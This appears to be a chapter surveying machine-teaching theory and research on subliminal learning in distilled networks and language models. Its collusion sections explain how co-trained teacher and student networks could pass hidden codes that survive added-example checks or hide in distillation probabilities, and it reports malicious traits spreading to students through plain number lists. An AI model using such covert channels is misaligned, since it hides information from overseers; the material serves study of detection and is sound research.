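A hundred examples seem far too many to teach that nothing is faulty. A person who knew that the teacher was trying to help would conclude this after seeing one working part, because the teacher would have shown a faulty part if there were one. Zilles, Lange and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method called recursive teaching in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011). The teacher and student both find the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, remove them from the class, work out new teaching sets for the concepts that remain, and repeat until none are left.

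*Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) defines a teaching plan as a list of all the concepts, c₁ to c_N, with a set of examples for each. Each set must distinguish its concept from those later in the list, but not necessarily from those earlier. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest set in a plan chosen to make that size as small as possible.

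On the faulty machine, the first round removes the 100 concepts with one faulty part, each of which takes one example to teach. The concept that nothing is faulty is then the only one left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, while the ordinary teaching dimension is 100. Zilles and colleagues stress that the teacher and student don't have to agree on an order beforehand, since each can work it out from the class. Goldman and Kearns had earlier noticed something similar. If a class is as hard to teach as its size allows, removing one particular concept lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

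Recursion doesn't help with the class of all labellings of n points, because every concept needs n examples in the first round and there are no easier ones to remove. Doliwa and colleagues prove that this is the only class on n points whose recursive teaching dimension is n. Three points, for example, have eight labellings, and each needs three examples. If the student knows that the three points are never all positive, two positive examples are enough to teach any labelling with two positives. After those labellings are removed, the remaining four have at most one positive, as in the faulty machine, and need one example or none. Excluding one labelling therefore reduces the dimension from 3 to 2.

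| Class on n points (n at least 2) | Number of concepts | Teaching dimension | VC dimension | Recursive teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | n + 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single points plus the empty set | n + 1 | n | 1 | 1 |
| All labellings | 2ⁿ | n | n | n |

A student that trusts its teacher gains most when a concept combines several conditions. Zilles and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no features, where the target requires the first feature to be absent and the second to be present. The teacher shows two positive cases, 0100 and 0111. A helpful teacher would vary any irrelevant feature, and only the last two change between these cases, so a trusting student concludes that the first two matter. A consistent student can't conclude this, since the rule "the second feature is present" also fits both cases. It also needs 1100 and 0000, two negative cases that each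 break one condition. Goldman and Kearns show that a consistent student needs r + 2 examples for a rule with r conditions, provided that some features are irrelevant. For a rule with 20 conditions among 30 features, a consistent student needs 22 examples and a trusting student needs two.

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero trial knew that someone had selected their puzzles and could ask themselves why. The student networks could not do this, because distillation adjusts their weights to fit whatever examples they are given. A person might therefore need fewer examples than a network even if both started with the same concept class.

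Mathematicians do not yet know exactly how the recursive teaching dimension relates to the VC dimension. The smallest class whose recursive teaching dimension exceeds its VC dimension has ten concepts on five points, with a recursive teaching dimension of 3 and a VC dimension of 2. Doliwa and colleagues combine copies of this class to make the gap arbitrarily large, though the ratio stays at three to two. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) proves that for finite classes the recursive teaching dimension grows no faster than the square of the VC dimension.

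The quadratic bound was still the best general one according to Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, and whether the square could be replaced by a fixed multiple was open. They also show that the usual way of proving such bounds, which repeatedly adds the few examples that eliminate the most concepts, cannot settle the question if it adds too few at a time. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) note in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* that a similar question is open for no-clash teaching, a model that can need even fewer examples and still excludes private codes. The quadratic bound already implies that if students can learn a finite class approximately from a few random examples, a cooperating teacher and student need only fairly few chosen examples to convey any concept in it exactly.

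### What a short lesson is evidence of

A counting argument shows how much a student's success from few examples can establish. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no cases and the teacher may show at most five. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose up to five cases and label them. A given student responds to each of these lessons with one table of 100 answers, so it can learn at most 2.5 billion of the roughly 10³⁰ possible tables. Even if the student only has to match 90 of the 100 answers, it can learn at most one table in 26 million.

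This holds for every student, whatever its concept class and whichever examples the teacher picks. If a candidate concept were an arbitrary table, drawn without regard to the student, a five-example lesson would almost certainly fail. Concepts with some regularity can be taught with far fewer examples than arbitrary ones. Goldman and Kearns show that six examples are enough to teach any rectangle on a grid to a student that knows the target is a rectangle. On a 20 by 20 grid, the student can label all 400 points correctly from those six examples.

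Success from few examples is thus good evidence that the concept is not arbitrary for that student. It doesn't show that the concept would be simple for another student, because the number of examples needed can vary greatly with the set of concepts a student considers. Suppose a concept labels 100 ordered cases, all of them negative. A student that considers only thresholds, where every case after a positive one is also positive, learns the concept from one example, the negative label on case 100. A student that expects at most one positive case needs all 100 examples. If only case 100 is positive instead, the first student needs two examples, cases 99 and 100, and the second needs only case 100. The first concept takes fewer examples for the first student, and the second concept takes fewer for the second student, so these counts can't establish which concept is simpler independent of the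 student.

A student's preferences among the concepts in a class have the same effect. Zhu describes the student as starting with a probability for each concept. The student then sets the probability to zero for any concept that the examples contradict, and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. In this framework, the ordinary teaching dimension corresponds to a student that starts with equal probabilities.

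Suppose instead that a student considers all 1,024 labellings of ten points but gives the target a probability of 10 per cent and the target's opposite 20 per cent. The other 1,022 labellings share the remaining 70 per cent equally. At each point the student chooses the label it thinks more probable. Before the lesson, it gives the correct label a probability of 45 per cent at every point, so it gets all ten wrong. One correct example eliminates the opposite labelling. The correct label then has a probability of 61 per cent at each of the other nine points, and the student gets all nine right.

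Before the lesson, this student already ranked the target above every other labelling but one, and the single example only ruled that one out. The first step of the student test would suggest that the student lacked the concept completely, and it would then seem to have learned a ten-point table from one example. This case is artificial, but it shows that a low score before teaching is weak evidence about how much the student has left to learn.

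A student that is a language model can often learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way of activating knowledge the model gained in its original training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the ability first appeared in models with around 100 billion parameters and has since spread to smaller ones. The same few examples may therefore teach a concept to a large model but not to a small one.

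If a language model learns a candidate concept from three examples in its prompt, the idea may already have appeared in the human writing it was trained on, in which case the concept isn't new. The student in the AlphaZero study could not have learned ideas from human games, but it shared its teacher's structure and early training. A pattern that suits that kind of network could be easy for the student but hard for other kinds of learner. Researchers could check this by teaching the same concept to students of different designs and comparing how many examples each one needs.

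### From the theory to a trained network

Researchers can't directly observe a network's concept class. They could define it as every set of answers that some setting of the weights would produce, but training reaches some of those settings far more readily than others. Zhu assumes the teacher knows both the student's class and exactly how the student learns from any examples. Zhu calls this a strong assumption and suggests that a teacher might instead estimate the student's state by testing it. Without that knowledge, researchers can report how many examples they used and whether the student learned, but not the smallest number that would have worked.

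Finding the smallest number of examples that teaches a concept is hard even when the class of concepts is known. Each example eliminates some of the target's rivals, and together the examples must eliminate them all. Goldman and Kearns, and Shinohara and Miyano, show that minimizing the number of examples is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always solves the problem quickly. A teacher can quickly find an approximate solution by always choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals. This uses at most the minimum number of examples times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. But it requires a list of the rivals, and no such list exists for a real network.

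Prototypes are also a poor choice for teaching a concept's boundary. Suppose the machine with the dial overheats from mark 600 upwards. The strongest cases of overheating are marks 998, 999 and 1,000, but a student that sees only those three could still place the threshold at any of 998 marks. If the held-out cases are prototypes too, say marks 990 to 997, a student that places the threshold at 300 gets a perfect score. Marks 599 and 600 would show exactly where the threshold is, although neither is a prototype. The near misses in Press and Golubev's chess test serve a similar purpose.

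Borderline examples take more effort to learn from if the student has trouble telling similar cases apart. Zhu models the effort for a pair of examples as c/g, where g is the gap between them. The best lesson then leaves a gap of exactly c, because a smaller gap would add more effort than precision.

A perfect teaching set guarantees that only one concept fits the examples, but the student still has to find it. Shinohara and Miyano show this with rules of the form "at least k of these features are present", where the student doesn't know k or which of the n features count. They give a fast way to construct a teaching set of at most 2n examples, so a rule over 20 features takes no more than 40. But if a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation is true, no fast method can reliably learn such rules from random examples and state them in this form. A similar problem arises when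 a network's training stalls before the network fits all the examples. A student may therefore fail to learn a concept that the examples fully determine, because the training procedure didn't find it.

Example counts from real lessons are also hard to compare with the theory. A consistent student gains nothing from seeing the same example twice, but the AlphaZero students went through their prototypes up to 50 times. Each prototype also came with AlphaZero's full policy, which is a list of 30 numbers in a position with 30 legal moves and can convey far more than a yes-or-no label. A few prototypes can therefore teach as much as many yes-or-no examples, and the limit of one table in 26 million does not apply to them because it assumes yes-or-no labels.

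## Collusion: passing a code instead of a concept

A teacher and a student can shorten a lesson to a single example if they agree beforehand on what each example stands for. Suppose they share a numbered set of 1,000 photographs and a numbered list of 1,000 concepts. Each concept labels every photograph positive or negative. To teach concept 412, the teacher shows photograph 412 with its correct label. The student looks up number 412 on the list and labels the other 999 photographs correctly.

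The teacher has shown only a true example, and the student passes any test on held-out photographs. But the student didn't need to look at the picture or its label. The lesson would have worked just as well if someone had filled in every concept on the list by tossing coins. About half of those concepts would fit the example, and the student could identify the right one only from the numbering.

Researchers call this collusion, or a coding trick. With a longer lesson of five photographs chosen from the 1,000, the teacher can name any of about 8 trillion concepts. In *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, Simon (2022) mentions a teacher that encodes a whole formula or neural network in the examples it chooses.

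Collusion weakens the argument that success from few examples is evidence of a pattern. A student with a codebook can still learn only the concepts in it, and an arbitrary table chosen without regard to the student would almost certainly not be there. But whoever writes the codebook can include the teacher's concept, however arbitrary it is.

A teacher and a student could come to share a code without anyone writing it down. If engineers trained the two together and rewarded both for the student's score, the pair would earn the reward as readily with a code as with a good lesson. Zilles and colleagues observe that a human teacher and a machine may be unable to agree on how to number concepts because they represent them differently. Two copies of one network would not have that difficulty.

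### The Goldman–Mathias criterion

The standard safeguard comes from Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, a technical report whose journal version appeared in 1996. They wanted to let a teacher tailor its lessons to a particular student without making collusion possible. Their criterion concerns what happens when the student sees more examples than the teacher chose. If a lesson leads the student to the right concept, the student must still choose that concept after someone adds any further examples that are true of it. Write T(c) for the lesson that teaches concept c, and L(S) for the concept the student chooses after seeing a set of examples S. The criterion is then

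L(T(c) ∪ A) = c, for every concept c and every set A of examples that are true of c

The sign ∪ combines the two sets. The combined set has no order, so the student can't tell which examples came from the teacher.

The numbering trick can fail when someone adds correctly labelled examples, even with only two concepts. Suppose concept 1 labels photographs 1 and 2 positive and photograph 3 negative, while concept 2 labels all three positive. The teacher shows photograph 1 to teach concept 1, and photograph 2 to teach concept 2. If the target is concept 1, someone may add photograph 2, since concept 1 also labels it positive. If the target is concept 2, someone may add photograph 1 for the same reason. Either way, the student sees the same two photographs, both labelled positive. It must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it abandons the right concept.

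Such conflicts are common in a long list of arbitrary concepts. If coin tosses decide which photographs fit each concept, any two concepts have a one-in-four chance of agreeing on both of the photographs used to name them, so a list of 1,000 concepts contains about 125,000 conflicting pairs.

Zilles and colleagues describe the added examples as the work of an adversary that may add true examples but may not remove or falsify any. They explain that this adversary is meant to stop the teacher from encoding information in the examples it leaves out. The numbering trick relies on such omissions, because photograph 412 identifies a concept only if the other 999 photographs are missing from the lesson.

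### Non-clashing teaching

The conflict between concepts 1 and 2 suggests a general rule. Two lessons clash if both concepts fit every example in both lessons. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) defined non-clashing teaching, whose only requirement is that no two lessons clash. For any two concepts c and c′, at least one example in T(c) ∪ T(c′) must contradict c or c′. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest that the largest lesson can be when no two lessons clash.

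No other method that meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion can work with smaller lessons. If two lessons clash, someone can add each lesson's examples to the other, and the student then gets the same set of examples for two different targets, as it did with the photographs. Any method that meets the criterion must therefore use non-clashing lessons.

Conversely, any set of non-clashing lessons works if the student picks a concept that fits all the examples and whose own lesson is among them. The target always qualifies, even if someone adds more true examples. If a second concept also qualified, both concepts would fit both lessons, which is a clash. So the student always finds the target.

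The machine with at most one faulty part shows how much this can shorten lessons. If a part is faulty, the teacher shows that part; otherwise the teacher shows nothing. The lessons for faults in parts 3 and 7 together contain two faulty parts, so neither concept fits them both. The lesson for a fault in part 3, combined with the empty lesson, contains a faulty part, which contradicts the concept that nothing is faulty. No two lessons clash, and none has more than one example.

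The student assumes that nothing is faulty until it sees a faulty part. If nothing is faulty, no true example will overturn that assumption. The teacher still needs some examples, because two empty lessons would clash. The no-clash teaching dimension of single points plus the empty set is therefore 1, whereas the ordinary teaching dimension is n, the number of parts in the machine.

Under recursive teaching, the largest lesson here also has one example. Recursive teaching lessons never clash, because each one separates its concept from every later concept in the teaching plan. The no-clash dimension is therefore never larger than the recursive teaching dimension, but it can be much smaller. Simon proves that for some classes of n concepts, the recursive teaching dimension grows roughly with the logarithm of n while the no-clash dimension stays at 1.

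### An open question about the VC dimension

Non-clashing lessons are the shortest that the criterion allows. Nobody knows whether the no-clash dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension, which limits how many random examples a student needs. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2022) reported in *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD* that no one had found a class where it does. The best general bound is the quadratic one for recursive teaching, which also covers non-clashing teaching because non-clashing lessons are never longer than recursive ones.

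*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, March 2026) announced a proof of this bound for all finite classes. The idea is to remove concepts from the class in rounds. If the VC dimension is d, each round removes concepts that some set of d labelled examples distinguishes from every other concept still in the class. Those d examples become the removed concept's lesson. These lessons could not clash, because each would contradict every concept that stayed in the class longer.

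The argument fails because a round may have no concept to remove. One counterexample is Warmuth's class, which has ten concepts on five points and a recursive teaching dimension larger than its VC dimension. Arrange the five points in a circle. Five of the concepts label two neighbouring points positive and the rest negative. The other five also label the point opposite the pair positive. The VC dimension is 2, so the first round needs two examples that fit only one concept. But any two labelled points fit at least two of the ten concepts. For instance, if the teacher shows two neighbouring positive points, the opposite point could be either positive or negative.

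Liu and Li's argument removes concepts in rounds, which produces a recursive teaching plan. If the argument worked, it would also prove that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, but Warmuth's class is a counterexample. The inequality they set out to prove may still be true. It holds even for Warmuth's class, for which Kirkpatrick and colleagues list a no-clash dimension of 2.

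In October 2026, Khazaliya and Kuske still described the general question as open, and did not cite Liu and Li. They settled it for a class based on planar graphs, which are networks of points that can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Each concept consists of one point and the points joined directly to it. They showed that non-clashing lessons for this class never need more than two examples, down from the best earlier bound of five, and that the number needed never exceeds the VC dimension. They also proved that deciding whether one example is enough is NP-hard, even for these simple concepts.

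### Honest students that fail

A student can violate the criterion without any prearranged code. Zilles and colleagues give an example that amounts to the overheating machine with a three-mark dial. The shortest ordinary lesson for "overheats from mark 2" is that mark 1 is safe and mark 2 is not. For "overheats from mark 3", it is that mark 2 is safe and mark 3 is not. Among the shortest lessons for the class, only the one for mark 2 includes "mark 1 is safe", so a student that expects those lessons could recognise the threshold at 2 from that example alone. It could likewise recognise the threshold at 3 from "mark 3 is unsafe".

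These shortened lessons clash. If mark 1 is safe and mark 3 is not, the threshold could be at 2 or 3, and the student can no longer tell which example the teacher chose. Yet the teacher and student each worked out the lessons from the class, without having to agree on a numbering.

Mansouri and colleagues argue that people often learn like this. In their illustration, a teacher asks a student to prove a theorem from premises A, B and C. The student finds a proof that uses only A and B, but begins to doubt it because the teacher presumably mentioned C for a reason, even though C is true and consistent with the proof. A student that treats every example as important will sometimes change its mind when someone adds unimportant ones.

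They therefore propose three weaker conditions. Adding concepts to a class should never make it easier to teach. Removing cases should never make the class easier to teach, as long as the remaining cases still distinguish all the concepts. No concept's lesson should contain the whole of another's. They also construct a teaching method that meets these conditions and never needs more examples than the VC dimension.

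The weaker conditions, however, do not exclude codes. *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2026) examines how small the sets of true examples can be when each concept has its own set and no set contains another. It shows that this minimum size also satisfies the first two conditions. The numbering trick is such an assignment, because no set of one photograph contains another. The Goldman–Mathias criterion is sometimes too strict, but replacing it with these weaker conditions would allow the trick it was designed to prevent.

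### Codes and errors that pass

Some codes meet even the Goldman–Mathias criterion. Suppose someone labels 100 cases by tossing a coin for each, and the teacher and student arrange the cases in 50 pairs, each with a left and a right member. They agree that the teacher will show the left member if the two labels match, and the right member if they differ. The student can then work out the other label in each pair from the labelled case it is shown. It sees 50 examples and gets all 50 held-out cases right, while a student without the code would get about 25 right on average.

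Adding true examples never exposes this code. The only case anyone can add to a pair is the missing member, and the student can then read that member's label directly. The student's conclusion stays the same, as the criterion requires. So a student can pass a test on held-out cases, and keep its answers whatever true examples someone adds, even when the labels have no pattern.

Zilles and colleagues define collusion differently, and their definition would rule out the code. They require the teacher and student to behave the same way if someone renumbers the cases or the concepts, or swaps positive and negative for one case throughout the class. Suppose someone makes that swap for the right-hand member of a pair. The class still contains every possible labelling, so the student faces the same class as before. If it sees a positive left-hand case, it still concludes that the right-hand case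 is positive, but the definition requires it to conclude that the case is negative. The definition does allow the shortened lessons for the dial, which the Goldman–Mathias criterion forbids, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other.

A student that already favours the right answer can also meet the criterion. The student that assumes its machine has no faults reaches that conclusion without a lesson, and no number of true examples will change it. A language model that learned a concept from its original training data may keep it in the same way. This stability doesn't show whether the lesson taught either student anything. Testing the student before the lesson helps, although a student can score low at that stage and still strongly favour the target.

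The criterion also does not protect a student from a teacher whose own concept is wrong, because "true" in the criterion means true of the concept being taught. Suppose a network has come to treat any animal photographed against the sky as a bird. It teaches this rule with well-chosen photographs, without using a code, and a student learns this false concept of a bird. Further photographs labelled by the same rule, including photographs of cats on rooftops labelled as birds, will support the student's conclusion.

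### Adding examples as a practical check

Researchers could use this criterion to add a check to the student test. They would teach one copy of the student with the teacher's examples alone and an identical copy with the same examples mixed with others from an independent source, then compare the two on held-out cases. This check is an inference from the theory, not an established procedure. Schut and colleagues taught concept prototypes and random positions to separate students, so their AlphaZero experiment did not test whether a student still learns from the prototypes when the two are mixed.

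Suppose a student labels 85 of 100 held-out photographs correctly after 20 examples from the teacher. If a copy of the student given 20 additional photographs scores 84, the teaching still works. If the copy scores 55, the original success may have depended on what the teacher left out. The criterion covers every possible addition, and an experiment can try only some, but a few are often enough to disrupt a crude code. With the numbered list of coin-toss concepts, adding one random photograph leaves the student with a rival to the target a quarter of the time. If researchers try ten such photographs, each on a fresh copy of the student, at least one will produce a rival 94 per cent of the time. Adding all ten at once produces a rival only about once in 200 tries, because the rival must fit all eleven examples. Researchers should therefore try small additions as well as large ones.

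A good score after the additions is informative only if the added photographs could not have taught the concept on their own. Enough true examples will lead any consistent student to the concept, whether or not the original lesson contained a code. Researchers would therefore need a third copy that studies only the additions. If that copy also scores 84, they can't conclude anything about the teacher's lesson from the good score.

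A fall in the score does not prove collusion either. A network adjusts its weights to fit everything it sees, so adding 20 ordinary photographs may dilute the effect of 20 excellent ones. Keeping the number of passes through the teacher's examples the same would remove part of this dilution. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) also shows that correctly labelled examples can harm learning even when there is no teacher to collude with. In its model, an adversary looks at a random set of examples and adds others that it chooses, all correctly labelled. These additions can prevent every known optimal learning algorithm from performing optimally. A student that accepts any concept consistent with all the examples is safer, because that concept must also fit the original random examples, so the guarantee based on the VC dimension still applies.

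The source of the added labels affects what the check can detect. If the teacher labels the new cases, a drop in the score suggests a code or dilution, because the labels all come from the same concept. If a zoologist or, in chess, an independent engine labels them, a drop may also mean that the teacher's concept is false. Running both versions would help separate these explanations. If a student keeps its conclusion with the teacher's labels but abandons it with the zoologist's, it has probably learned the teacher's mistake.

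Researchers would have to replace examples as well as add them to catch the code based on pairs. If a referee chose at random which member of each pair to show, the student would decode the wrong message half the time and score no better than guessing. Replacing well-chosen examples may make an honest lesson worse, so it would help to also give the original lesson to an unrelated student that had no chance to agree on a code. If that student learns the concept too, the examples probably contain more than a private message.

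All of these checks change which examples the student sees, so they would not catch a message hidden in the exact probabilities that a teacher supplies during distillation. The teacher could pass such a message even if someone else chose every example.

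## Students that learn what the lessons do not show

A student network can acquire a teacher's trait from data that does not mention or display it, even if nobody has arranged a code to convey it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning and reported it in *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 preprint that appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, a language model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on the lists came to favour owls too.

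The student test assumes that a student improves because of what the examples show. But if being related to the teacher can also help, a related student may improve on held-out cases even when an unrelated student would learn nothing from the same examples.

### Numbers that carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher is a language model with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, such as "You love cats". Researchers ask it to continue sequences like 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student is a fresh copy of the same model that never sees the system prompt. Researchers fine-tune it, or train it further, on the remaining replies, then ask it in many different ways what its favourite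 animal is.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely available model from Alibaba. The original model named the cat in 3.1 per cent of 2,000 answers, and a student of the cat-loving teacher named it in 91.1 per cent. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, named it in 2.9 per cent, so practice at writing numbers did not cause the increase.

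More worrying traits can spread in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen teacher a malicious system prompt and trained its students only on numbers. The students' rate of malicious answers rose from zero to 29.5 per cent.

However, a favourite animal is not much of a concept. According to Nature Asia's summary of the original study, Cloud and colleagues consider the simplicity of the traits a limitation. They also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to the student test, because the student acquires a skill that it can apply to new cases.

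### Reading digits after studying noise

Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this second experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network takes a picture of a handwritten digit and produces 13 numbers. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three have no meaning. The teacher is trained on 50,000 labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The three spare outputs change anyway, because they depend on the same hidden units.

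The student starts with the same random weights as the teacher did. Training uses 60,000 pictures of random noise and adjusts the student's weights until its three spare outputs match the teacher's. It uses no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher. Yet when Kitkana and Arora tested students trained this way on real digits, they got 55 per cent right on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

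In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues found that a student reached 75.2 per cent when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5 per cent when it did not. They also found that students learned better from random noise than from real pictures of digits. The noise images contained no digits, so nobody could have discovered what these students were learning by inspecting them.

### Why a shared start matters

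A short calculation explains much of this. Let a network's weights be the list θ, and its outputs on the lesson's inputs be f(θ). The student and teacher both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's training changes its weights by Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how fast each output changes as each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about JΔ.

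Suppose the student learns by reducing the squared error ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ)‖². At the start, the slope of this error is −JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Training moves the weights down the slope, so one small step of size η is

step = η JᵀJΔ

To find out whether the step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ, number by number, and add the results:

Δ · step = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖²

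The last expression is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero only if, to a first approximation, the teacher's training left these outputs unchanged. Otherwise the student moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, regardless of what the inputs are or what the outputs mean.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and one spare output. The teacher's training changed the weights by Δ = (3, −1), and J is (1, 2), so the spare output rose by 3 − 2 = 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student's first step is (0.1, 0.2). This moves the second weight away from the teacher's, but the step's dot product with Δ is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the student's distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 3.14.

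Suppose an unrelated student's output is also 1 below the teacher's, but its J is (−1, 1). Its first step is (−0.1, 0.1), which brings its output closer to the teacher's. But the product of this step with Δ is −0.4, so the step goes against the change that the teacher's training made. When the student has a different starting point from the teacher, this product can be positive or negative.

The calculation also applies to the KL divergence that Schut and colleagues used to teach chess. When two sets of probabilities are close, KL divergence behaves like a weighted squared error. The weights are all positive, so the product with Δ still cannot be negative.

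Moving towards the teacher does not guarantee that a student gains any particular ability the teacher has. If the teacher took a single small step to read digits better, Δ points in the direction that improves digit reading fastest, and a student that moves partly along Δ should improve a little too. But real teachers and students take thousands of steps, and J changes along the way.

Kitkana and Arora therefore measured how closely each of the student's training steps aligned with the direction that would most improve digit reading, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The alignment averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78 per cent of steps. When they removed the helpful part of every step that had one, accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, while the students matched the teacher's spare outputs about as well as before. This is good evidence that the slight alignment,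 repeated over training, produced the skill.

Teacher and student don't need to share every starting weight. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave digit students new random weights in both hidden layers but kept the teacher's starting weights in the output layer. The students still learned to read digits if there were enough spare outputs, and so did a student with a different type of hidden layer. The paper's explanation is that a student can match many spare outputs only by building hidden activations like the teacher's. The student's digit outputs can then classify digits from those activations because their weights still resemble the teacher's. When the researchers gave the digit outputs new random weights, accuracy stayed at chance. A student with new hidden layers and a copied output layer is therefore still related to its teacher.

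### What carries the trait in language models

Researchers disagree about how a student can pick up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to a few "divergence tokens", the places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Brockers and colleagues put these at about 5 per cent of the total. These findings locate the signal but don't explain why copying those numbers would lead a student to prefer cats.

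In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an answer based on directions in a network, like the direction for beaks. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took the average shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations and treated it as a steering vector. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added it to a model without the system prompt, students trained on that model's numbers acquired the preference. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behaviour.

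The proposal also predicts that students will not acquire a preference for an animal if adding the vector does not make the model name that animal as its favourite. The prediction held for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs in Qwen.

Blank and colleagues argue that different models use different directions for the same idea, so traits should not pass between them. When they steered OLMo, an open model, towards a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait. This evidence is indirect, because they did not train either model on the other's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by treating the teacher as a random network that scrambles a preference into number frequencies, so only a student with the same scrambling can recover the preference.

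Liu and colleagues trained students on number lists from teachers built on different models, using Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. From each teacher's 40,000 lists, they chose the 10,000 that seemed most likely to influence the student being trained. Students named the owl in 6.8 to 29.3 per cent of answers when the teacher was built on the same model, and in 0.8 to 2.1 per cent when it was built on a different one. Untrained Qwen and Llama named it in about 1 per cent.

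Nief and colleagues question whether the effect is general even within one model. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complex a change it can make. They found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers with the standard prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of the training method.

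Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, showed that the first part of this result came from the settings. Earlier comparisons had used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank. With a suitable rate for each, low-rank students acquired the trait from 10,000 number lists. Students trained at high ranks or with full fine-tuning also acquired it, but needed many more lists, up to a million for full fine-tuning. Training on the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times worked less well than training on 25,800 different lists twice. So LoRA is not necessary for the effect, although it makes it much easier to produce. Feng's experiments do not address the dependence on the system prompt.

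### Transfer between different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) give the strongest evidence that traits can cross between models. They used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers released versions with different starting weights and orders of training data. For each student of a biased teacher, they trained a control student on numbers from the same model without the bias. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

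| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The 14 per cent for different architectures is well above the 4 per cent or so that chance would seldom exceed, so a shared start is not strictly necessary. But the last column covers only students that had already beaten every control, so its figure of 2.5 points overstates what a typical student of a different architecture gained. The larger effects between different Pythia models often needed long training that damaged the students' ordinary use of language.

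The pattern changes when students learn from the teacher's full output probabilities. The student writes ordinary text, and the teacher supplies a probability for every word that could come next. Tang and colleagues screened the text for the target animal and related words. The trait passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and students built on the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

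A likely reason is that the full probabilities contain evidence of the trait that a person reading the text would not see. A teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a little extra probability in many places, and any student that shares its vocabulary can learn from that. Schrodi and colleagues also consider transfer unsurprising when students see the full probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested the idea with lessons that used only the teacher's ten most probable words. When they removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Between copies of the same model, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. Some of the remaining transfer may come from other words related to bears, and the rest would have to depend on shared weights.

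### An earlier checkpoint as the student

These experiments used digit networks and language models, so applying their results to the student test is an inference. Going by the theory alone, subliminal learning is most likely when the student is an earlier checkpoint of its teacher and trains on the teacher's full output probabilities. Schut and colleagues' chess students meet both conditions.

The calculation fits a checkpoint well because the teacher's later training started from it. If θ₀ is the AlphaZero checkpoint from 16,000 iterations, then Δ is everything that AlphaZero learned afterwards. Training on any position where AlphaZero's probabilities differ from the checkpoint's should then move the student some way along Δ. This might improve its choices on held-out prototypes even if the prototypes it studied had nothing in common.

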